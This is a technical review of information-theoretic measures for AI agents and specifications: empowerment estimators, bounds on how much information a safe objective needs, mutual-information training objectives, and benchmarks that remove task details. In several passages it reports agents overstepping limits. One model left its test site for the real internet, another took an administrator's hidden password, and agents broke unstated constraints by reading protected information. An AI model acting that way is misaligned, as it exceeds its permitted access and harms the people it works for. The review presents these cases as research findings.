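Empowerment concerns the link from an agent's actions to their results. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. They treat the environment as a communication channel, with the agent's action A as the input and a later state S′ as the output. The empowerment of a state s is the capacity of this channel, which is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions can achieve:

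Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A;S′|s)

Suppose a mouse can push a ball left or right, and the ball rolls the wrong way one time in five. If the mouse pushes each way equally often, the mutual information between its pushes and the ball's position is 0.193 nats. No other mix of pushes gives more, so this is the channel's capacity, which is the mouse's empowerment. A mouse that pushes left nine times in ten achieves only 0.073 nats, and one that always pushes left achieves none, but their empowerment is still 0.193 nats because it depends on what they could control, whatever they actually do.

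The maximum requires a calculation that ordinary mutual information does not. The standard method, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, starts with any probabilities for the actions and repeats two steps:

1. Compute the overall distribution of later states that these probabilities produce.
2. Multiply each action's probability by e^KL, where KL is the divergence of that action's results from the overall distribution, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

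Actions with distinctive results become more common. One round lowers the mouse's share of left pushes from 0.90 to 0.83, and further rounds lower it to 0.50.

The algorithm needs the distribution of results for every action in every state, but an evaluator cannot try every action when an agent's actions are texts. Estimating these distributions from samples also introduces upward bias in two ways. The plug-in estimate is already too high for actions with no effect, and the maximisation then favours actions that happened to look distinctive in the sample.

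### An estimator for language model agents

Song and colleagues define "effective empowerment" without maximising over ways of choosing actions. It is the mutual information between the action and a later state when the agent chooses actions by its own policy, averaged over the states it visits. The number of steps to the later state is random, with smaller numbers more likely. For each state, this mutual information is at most the channel capacity, so it can understate what the agent could do, which the original measure was meant to capture.

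The quantity depends heavily on which goals the agent receives. It cannot exceed the uncertainty about the next action, so an agent that always makes the same move in a given state scores zero there, even if that move is excellent. Song and colleagues' agents pursued many different goals, which made their actions vary. The researchers call the measure "goal-agnostic" because the estimator does not take these goals as input.

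Varied goals also make it harder to tell causation from correlation. If an agent announces which of two pages it will visit and visits that page ten steps later, the announcement has ln 2 nats of information about the result even if it has no effect on that result, because the agent's goal determines both. Channel capacity avoids this problem because it treats actions as free choices.

The estimator, called EELMA, works as follows:

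1. Take triples from recorded runs: an observation, the action that followed and a later observation.
2. Turn each text into a short list of numbers with a pretrained language model and a small additional network.
3. Train one critic with InfoNCE to match the present observation to the later one, and another to match the observation and action together to the later one. The wrong candidates come from other runs.
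4. For the true triples, subtract the average score of the critic without the action from the average score of the critic with it.

Each InfoNCE objective has a ceiling of ln K nats for K candidates, or 6 bits for 64 candidates. For the critic that sees the action, this ceiling must be high enough to cover everything the observation and action together reveal. On a website, the current page may already reveal most of those 6 bits about a page a few steps later, since the two usually belong to the same site and task. That would leave little room for the action's contribution.

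The final subtraction uses raw scores instead of the two bounds, so the estimate has no strict upper limit. It is not a lower bound either. Under InfoNCE, each critic's scores can include an added amount that depends only on that critic's own inputs, and the two amounts need not cancel. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the estimate when K is finite. Ryu and colleagues' anchor method, which fixes the scale of the scores, might remove this bias.

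The researchers tested EELMA on small grid puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could compute the correct value by counting transitions between states. The typical error for a single state was 0.06 bits on the grids and 0.16 bits on the Tower of Hanoi. When another model rephrased the observations, EELMA's errors were 0.05 and 0.13 bits, while those of direct counting were 0.30 and 0.44 bits, because counting treats each new wording as a new state. Removing an agent's chain of thought lowered its estimated effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on a grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits on the Tower of Hanoi. These drops are larger than the typical errors, but many smaller differences would not be.

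### What the estimates track

Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as a stand-in for general capability. The theory behind this assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states, so an agent that can steer towards many different states does well on average. However, real tasks usually reward only a few states.

On WebArena, a test of web browsing with four kinds of site, the estimates generally rose with performance on three sites but showed no relation to performance on the shopping site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the estimates had a rank correlation with reward of 0.39. With so few points, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in seven. Measures of variety in an agent's behaviour had weaker correlations with reward, between −0.04 and 0.16.

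The estimates ranked some models wrongly. On the Reddit site, OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o-mini completed 5%, but o3 had the lower estimate, at 0.39 bits compared with 0.42. A Qwen model did badly on the same site but still had a fairly high estimate. In 40% of its runs, it left the test site for the real internet and reached many different, irrelevant pages.

In a test of customer-service agents, the estimates rose with model size for airline tasks, from 0.59 to 0.74 bits, but fell with size for retail tasks. The smaller models made many kinds of invalid requests and received many kinds of error messages, which the estimator counted as influence over the environment. All the models failed at least 93% of these tasks.

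The estimates also help to find important moments within a run. In one experiment, an agent had to find an administrator's hidden password before it could do its work, and GPT-4o found it in 137 of 182 runs. The estimates averaged 0.27 bits for typing valid login details and −0.09 bits for typing invalid ones. The true value for a single action is a KL divergence and cannot be negative, so the second average is too low by at least 0.09 bits. The gap between the averages is still large enough to distinguish valid logins from invalid ones.

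Evaluators can therefore use effective empowerment to compare agents within one environment, if they give every agent the same goals and check whether the states the agents reach are relevant. The bias of the estimates is unknown, and their size depends on the goals chosen and how far ahead the evaluator looks. This means the estimates have no reliable absolute meaning, and a threshold such as "restrict any agent above 0.5 bits" would have no basis.

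Song and colleagues did not train agents to raise the estimate, and they warn that doing so could encourage unsafe exploration. In the login experiment, for example, an agent trained this way would receive a higher reward for obtaining an administrator's password, whether or not its task required one.

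## Information between what people want and what they specify

The last of the six metrics describes the instructions people give a system, while the others describe how the system behaves. Under this proposal, a specification, such as a prompt, a list of principles or a reward function, is better the more information it carries about the intended goal. Suppose a manager wants one of eight equally likely reports, and the request narrows the choice to two. The request carries ln 4 = 1.39 nats of the ln 8 = 2.08 nats needed to identify the report.

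Information about what people want is necessary for a good specification but not sufficient. A proxy reward that reverses every preference, r̂ = −r\*, carries complete information about the true reward r\*, because anyone who knows about the reversal can undo it. But an agent that maximises r̂ would pursue whatever people want least.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues derive a minimum for a model in which a designer gives an agent a fixed proxy reward. The agent learns how its environment works and then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1.

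They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between two baselines. The first is the best an agent can do with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the performance of a highly capable agent that optimises a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world to score well on an arbitrary measure, and the average true reward would be close to zero.

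The theorem also depends on how attainable outcomes are. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that understands its environment can bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. If p is the highest attainability of any outcome, an agent can reach the threshold only if

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V‖v)

Here v is the average true reward at the second baseline plus half its standard deviation. The KL term compares two yes-or-no distributions, the first with probability V of "yes" and the second with probability v.

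If V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p is one in a million, the KL term is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) = 1.61 nats, or 2.33 bits. The proxy therefore needs at least 2.3 million bits of information about the true reward.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simplified case, in which every outcome is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0) and a share v of outcomes are good:

1. Sort the outcomes at random into 1/p groups. Only one group, also picked at random, turns out to be attainable.
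2. The agent takes the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in the attainable group. The designer does not know which group this will be, so the proxy has to rank a good outcome first in many groups.
3. Without information from the designer, the top outcome in a group is good with probability v. By the data processing inequality, raising this probability to V takes at least KL(V‖v) of information about that group's rewards.
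4. The rewards in different groups are independent, so the amounts add up. Because KL divergence is convex, the total is at least 1/p times KL(V‖v) even if the proxy does better in some groups than in others.

The proxy is in effect a contingency plan, and most of the 2.3 million bits concern outcomes that will turn out to be unattainable.

### How far to trust the bound

The theorem assumes that what the designer wants is unrelated to what is attainable, and that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Human preferences are much more regular than the second assumption allows. If it held, learning that people dislike one blackout would reveal nothing about whether they dislike another.

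A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and rewards in different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the highest attainability of any cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not lower the bound much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If they are attainable in exactly the same environments and the environment is deterministic, p does not change. But suppose a cell contains 1,000 outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million, independently of the others. The agent can then reach the cell in about one environment in 1,000, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. If some cell is attainable in nearly every environment, the bound is only two or three bits.

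The paper gives no measured values for V, v or p, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. At Scarlett's rate of 1.34 bits per character, 2.3 million bits would take about 300,000 words of English, which is long but possible to write. With p at one in a trillion, the requirement would be about 290 gigabytes. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. But the KL term measures the information needed to pick out some acceptable outcome, which can be far less than a full description of one. With V = 0.5, the KL term reaches a terabyte only if v is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

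The bound also applies only to an agent that optimises a fixed objective as hard as it can. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a tiny amount of information lets an agent do better than the harmless baseline if a penalty keeps it close to uninformed behaviour. We therefore cannot tell from the number of bits whether a specification is safe unless we also know how strongly the agent will optimise it.

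### Measuring how much is there

A specification's length in bits is an upper limit on the information it contains, as the first section explained. If the length may vary with the message, the average length can be slightly smaller than the information, but for 2.3 million bits the difference is at most 23 bits. A data set of 100,000 yes-or-no comparisons contains at most 100,000 bits, as long as the choice of examples reveals nothing about the designer's wishes. If the theorem's assumptions and the values above were right, that would be less than the specification needs. Length cannot show that a specification has enough information, because a long one may be repetitive or irrelevant.

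The amount of information a request gives about what a person wants depends on the prior distribution an analyst chooses, because nobody can sample one person's intention repeatedly. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, or might want every repeated number gone, which leaves 1, 3, 4. Adding the desired output to the request shows which reading the user meant. An analyst who considers the two readings equally likely would calculate that the output adds 0.69 nats of information, while one who thinks 95% of people mean the first reading would calculate 0.20 nats.

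The same difficulty affects background knowledge, because a language model has already learned a lot about human preferences from text. An analyst can count that text as part of the message or build it into the prior, and the second choice makes the instruction look much less informative.

### Counting recovered intentions

The mutual information between what people want and what they specify can be estimated when the evaluator sets the distribution of intentions. Suppose an evaluator writes down eight intentions and assigns one at random to each participant. The participant writes a specification, and a reader who sees only that text guesses which of the eight it expresses. After 200 trials, the evaluator has an eight-by-eight table of intentions and guesses, and can estimate the mutual information from its counts.

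The bias formula for counting gives 7 × 7/400 ≈ 0.12 nats, while the mutual information can be at most ln 8 ≈ 2.08 nats. If readers are right 80% of the time and their errors are spread evenly, the true information between intention and guess is 1.19 nats and the plug-in estimate averages about 1.3. The intention affects the guess only through the specification, so by the data processing inequality the specification carries at least 1.19 nats about the intention, and a better reader might extract more than these readers did.

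The evaluator can also turn the readers' accuracy into a lower bound on the information. If the specifications carried no information, readers would guess correctly one time in eight. If 160 of 200 independent guesses are correct, the true accuracy is at least 0.726 with 99% confidence. The KL divergence between success probabilities of 0.726 and 0.125 is 0.96 nats, so at that confidence level the specifications carry at least 0.96 nats of information on average.

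Larger amounts of information can be measured if an intention consists of separate details. The evaluator might set 20 yes-or-no details by independent coin flips and ask the reader to recover each one. Because the details are independent, the total information is at least the sum of the information about each. With 90% accuracy on every detail, that sum is 20 × 0.368 ≈ 7.4 nats, and the counting bias with 200 trials is about 0.05 nats.

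Participants can copy intentions given as written sentences, so it would be better to give them examples of the desired result. Almost any text can distinguish eight very different goals, and the test can reveal only ambiguities that the evaluator thought of when choosing the intentions. If the reader is instead the AI system that will carry out the instructions, the result shows how much of the intention that system can use, which may matter more than how much a careful person could recover.

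### Training responses to reflect written principles

Some training methods measure the information shared between written principles and a model's responses. In 2024, Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues introduced SAMI (Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information). As Seneque, Ho and colleagues describe in *ENIGMA* (2025), SAMI trains a language model to increase the mutual information between its responses and a constitution (a set of written principles), given the prompt. It needs no human ratings. The researchers choose which constitution the model sees, so they know the distribution of constitutions, unlike that of a user's intentions.

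SAMI uses InfoNCE to match each response to the constitution that produced it, with the model's own probabilities as the critic. The estimate therefore cannot exceed ln K for K constitutions and tends to be too low. A high value shows that responses depend on the constitution, but not that they follow it. A model that did the opposite of every principle, or opened its responses with a different greeting for each constitution, could score just as well.

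Seneque and colleagues at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation combined a similar objective with reinforcement learning to train Gemma-3-1B, a small open-weight model, using nine of the broadcaster's editorial principles. Their measure compares the true principle with two others, so it cannot exceed ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats. They trained two versions, called "high" and "low" after the ratings an index gave two lists of principles before training, and compared them with versions trained only to use the right answer format. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GPQA contains hard science questions.

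| Model | Information score, nats | TruthfulQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Not reported | 38.1% | 13.6% |
| Format reward only | −0.019 | 36.1% | 14.1% |
| Format reward with random noise | 0.008 | 33.9% | 18.3% |
| ENIGMA, "high" | 0.094 | 50.2% | 20.5% |
| ENIGMA, "low" | 0.102 | 24.0% | 23.7% |

The two ENIGMA versions have almost the same information score, but one did much better on TruthfulQA than the original model and the other did much worse, so the score evidently did not predict truthfulness here. The cause of the difference is unclear. The two versions' lists of principles differ only in the negative principles, and the training procedure as described draws its comparisons from the nine positive ones, which are the same in both lists. With one run of each version, chance may explain part of the gap. TruthfulQA also accepts "I have no comment" as a correct answer,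 and the "high" version gave that answer in a published example.

The score is probably far too low because it divides each response's log-probability by its length before comparing principles. If a 100-token response is e⁵ (about 148) times as likely under its own principle as under either of the other two, the full log-probabilities would give a score of 1.09 nats, almost the maximum. Dividing by length shrinks the difference from 5 nats to 0.05 and the score to 0.03. A score of 0.09 may therefore come from responses whose principle can be identified almost perfectly.

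Seneque and colleagues call the score a valid lower bound in one passage and only a diagnostic in another. The bound requires the two wrong principles to come from the same distribution as the right one, which would be true if the researchers assigned principles uniformly at random. But they report the score only for responses with the right format and low entropy, so the bound may not hold for the rest.

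### A difference of token entropies

In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjust training on preference data using a score they call mutual information. Each item in the data has a query, a preferred response and a rejected one. For each response, they compute the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at every position, with and without the query. The score is the average entropy without the query minus the average with it. Their description is unclear about whether the average without the query is computed over the given response or over text the model generates itself.

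This score is computed for a single query and response, whereas the mutual information between query and response is an average over many, so the score can be negative. If a model would answer yes with probability 0.9 without the query and 0.5 with it, the score is 0.325 − 0.693 = −0.368 nats. The score can also be zero even when the query strongly affects the response. If a query changes the probability of yes from 0.9 to 0.1, the two entropies are equal, although the KL divergence between the two distributions is 1.76 nats.

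The calculation uses exact probabilities, so for a fixed text it has no sampling error. The result is at most the log of the vocabulary size, about 12 nats per token for a vocabulary of 150,000. The remaining error comes from the definition. It can make the result too high or too low, and more data does not reduce it.

The method gives less weight to whichever response in a pair has the higher score. In tests on Qwen2-7B, the share of safe responses to harmful requests rose from 84.0% with ordinary training to 92.0% with the full method. The weights alone raised it only to 85.3%. Most of the gain appeared when the researchers combined them with a factor that keeps the overall size of each training step steady. Calculating the weights also requires raising each score to the power of 1.5, which does not give a real number if the score is negative. The improvement may be real, but it does not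 show that the score measures information. The score also does not reflect what people want, because it would stay the same if someone swapped the labels "preferred" and "rejected".

### Tests and mutations

Lahiri describes two measures for checking formal software specifications without estimating information. Such a specification states, in checkable form, the conditions a program's output must satisfy. It is sound if it accepts the correct output in every test, and its completeness is the share of deliberately altered, wrong outputs that it rejects.

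In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it also accepts an empty result. Suppose the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, so the correct output is 2, 3. Four possible mutations are an empty list, the single number 2, the list 2, 2, 3 and the list 2, 3, 4. The specification accepts the first two and rejects the others, so its completeness is 50%. Also requiring the result to include every shared element raises completeness to 100%.

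Automated checks of this kind found three mislabelled and two inconsistent specifications that human reviewers had missed. Lahiri also reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs collected from large Java projects.

The correct outputs still have to come from the user. The TiCoder system asks for them efficiently by generating several candidate programs and showing the user a test that some pass and others fail. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. Each yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information, and gives a full bit when the candidates that pass the test are together as plausible as those that fail. Three well-chosen tests could therefore separate eight equally plausible programs.

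Soundness can detect a specification that reliably describes the wrong thing, which mutual information cannot. But completeness depends on the chosen mutations and is a poor guide to how many alternatives remain. Rejecting 99% of wrong outputs looks almost as good as rejecting 99.99%, but if all outputs were equally plausible beforehand, the first specification would leave about one in 100 and the second about one in 10,000, which is 4.6 nats of information against 9.2. Measuring in nats also gives more weight to a likely misreading than to an unlikely one, while a simple count of mutations weights them equally.

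### Removing details from a task

A more direct approach is to leave out part of a specification and measure how much worse the results get. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 48 computer tasks in *AM-Bench*. They obscured or omitted each task's goal, context or constraints, and ran five models with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and context. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the original task and obeyed all of its constraints, including any removed from the instructions. The table gives averages over 2,880 runs per condition.

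| Instructions | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

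When the constraints were missing, agents completed as many tasks as before, but never without breaking those constraints. A developer who checked only whether tasks were completed would have missed the problem. Part of the effect comes from the test's design, which gave agents tools that could break the constraints, such as tools for reading protected information.

Some agents asked for clarification. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had received the complete instructions, the success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the original instructions lacked a goal, but only from 0% to 3.2% when they lacked constraints.

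*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed one or two details from tasks in existing tests. On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, the share of tasks that models from late 2025 solved at least once in three attempts fell from 87–100% to 39–47%. Letting the agents question a simulated user recovered 21 to 32 percentage points. The fall was this large partly because the researchers picked half of the altered tasks from those that agents always failed without the missing detail. On a set of programming tasks with fewer such cases, success fell less, from 87–96% to 69–79%.

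These experiments need no prior over intentions, and they show which details matter, which a measurement in nats does not. Specifying a button's colour from 1,000 equally likely shades takes 6.9 nats. Specifying whether an agent may delete customer records takes at most 0.69 nats, but leaving that out could do far more damage.

However, a fall in success does not show how much information is missing, because it also depends on how well the agent guesses. If a missing detail had two equally likely values, an agent that guesses would succeed half the time, but one that always assumes the wrong value would never succeed. Once success reaches zero, the measure cannot distinguish a gap of one bit from a gap of a million bits. For the tasks with missing constraints, a developer therefore cannot use it to determine whether the instructions need one more sentence or another hundred pages.
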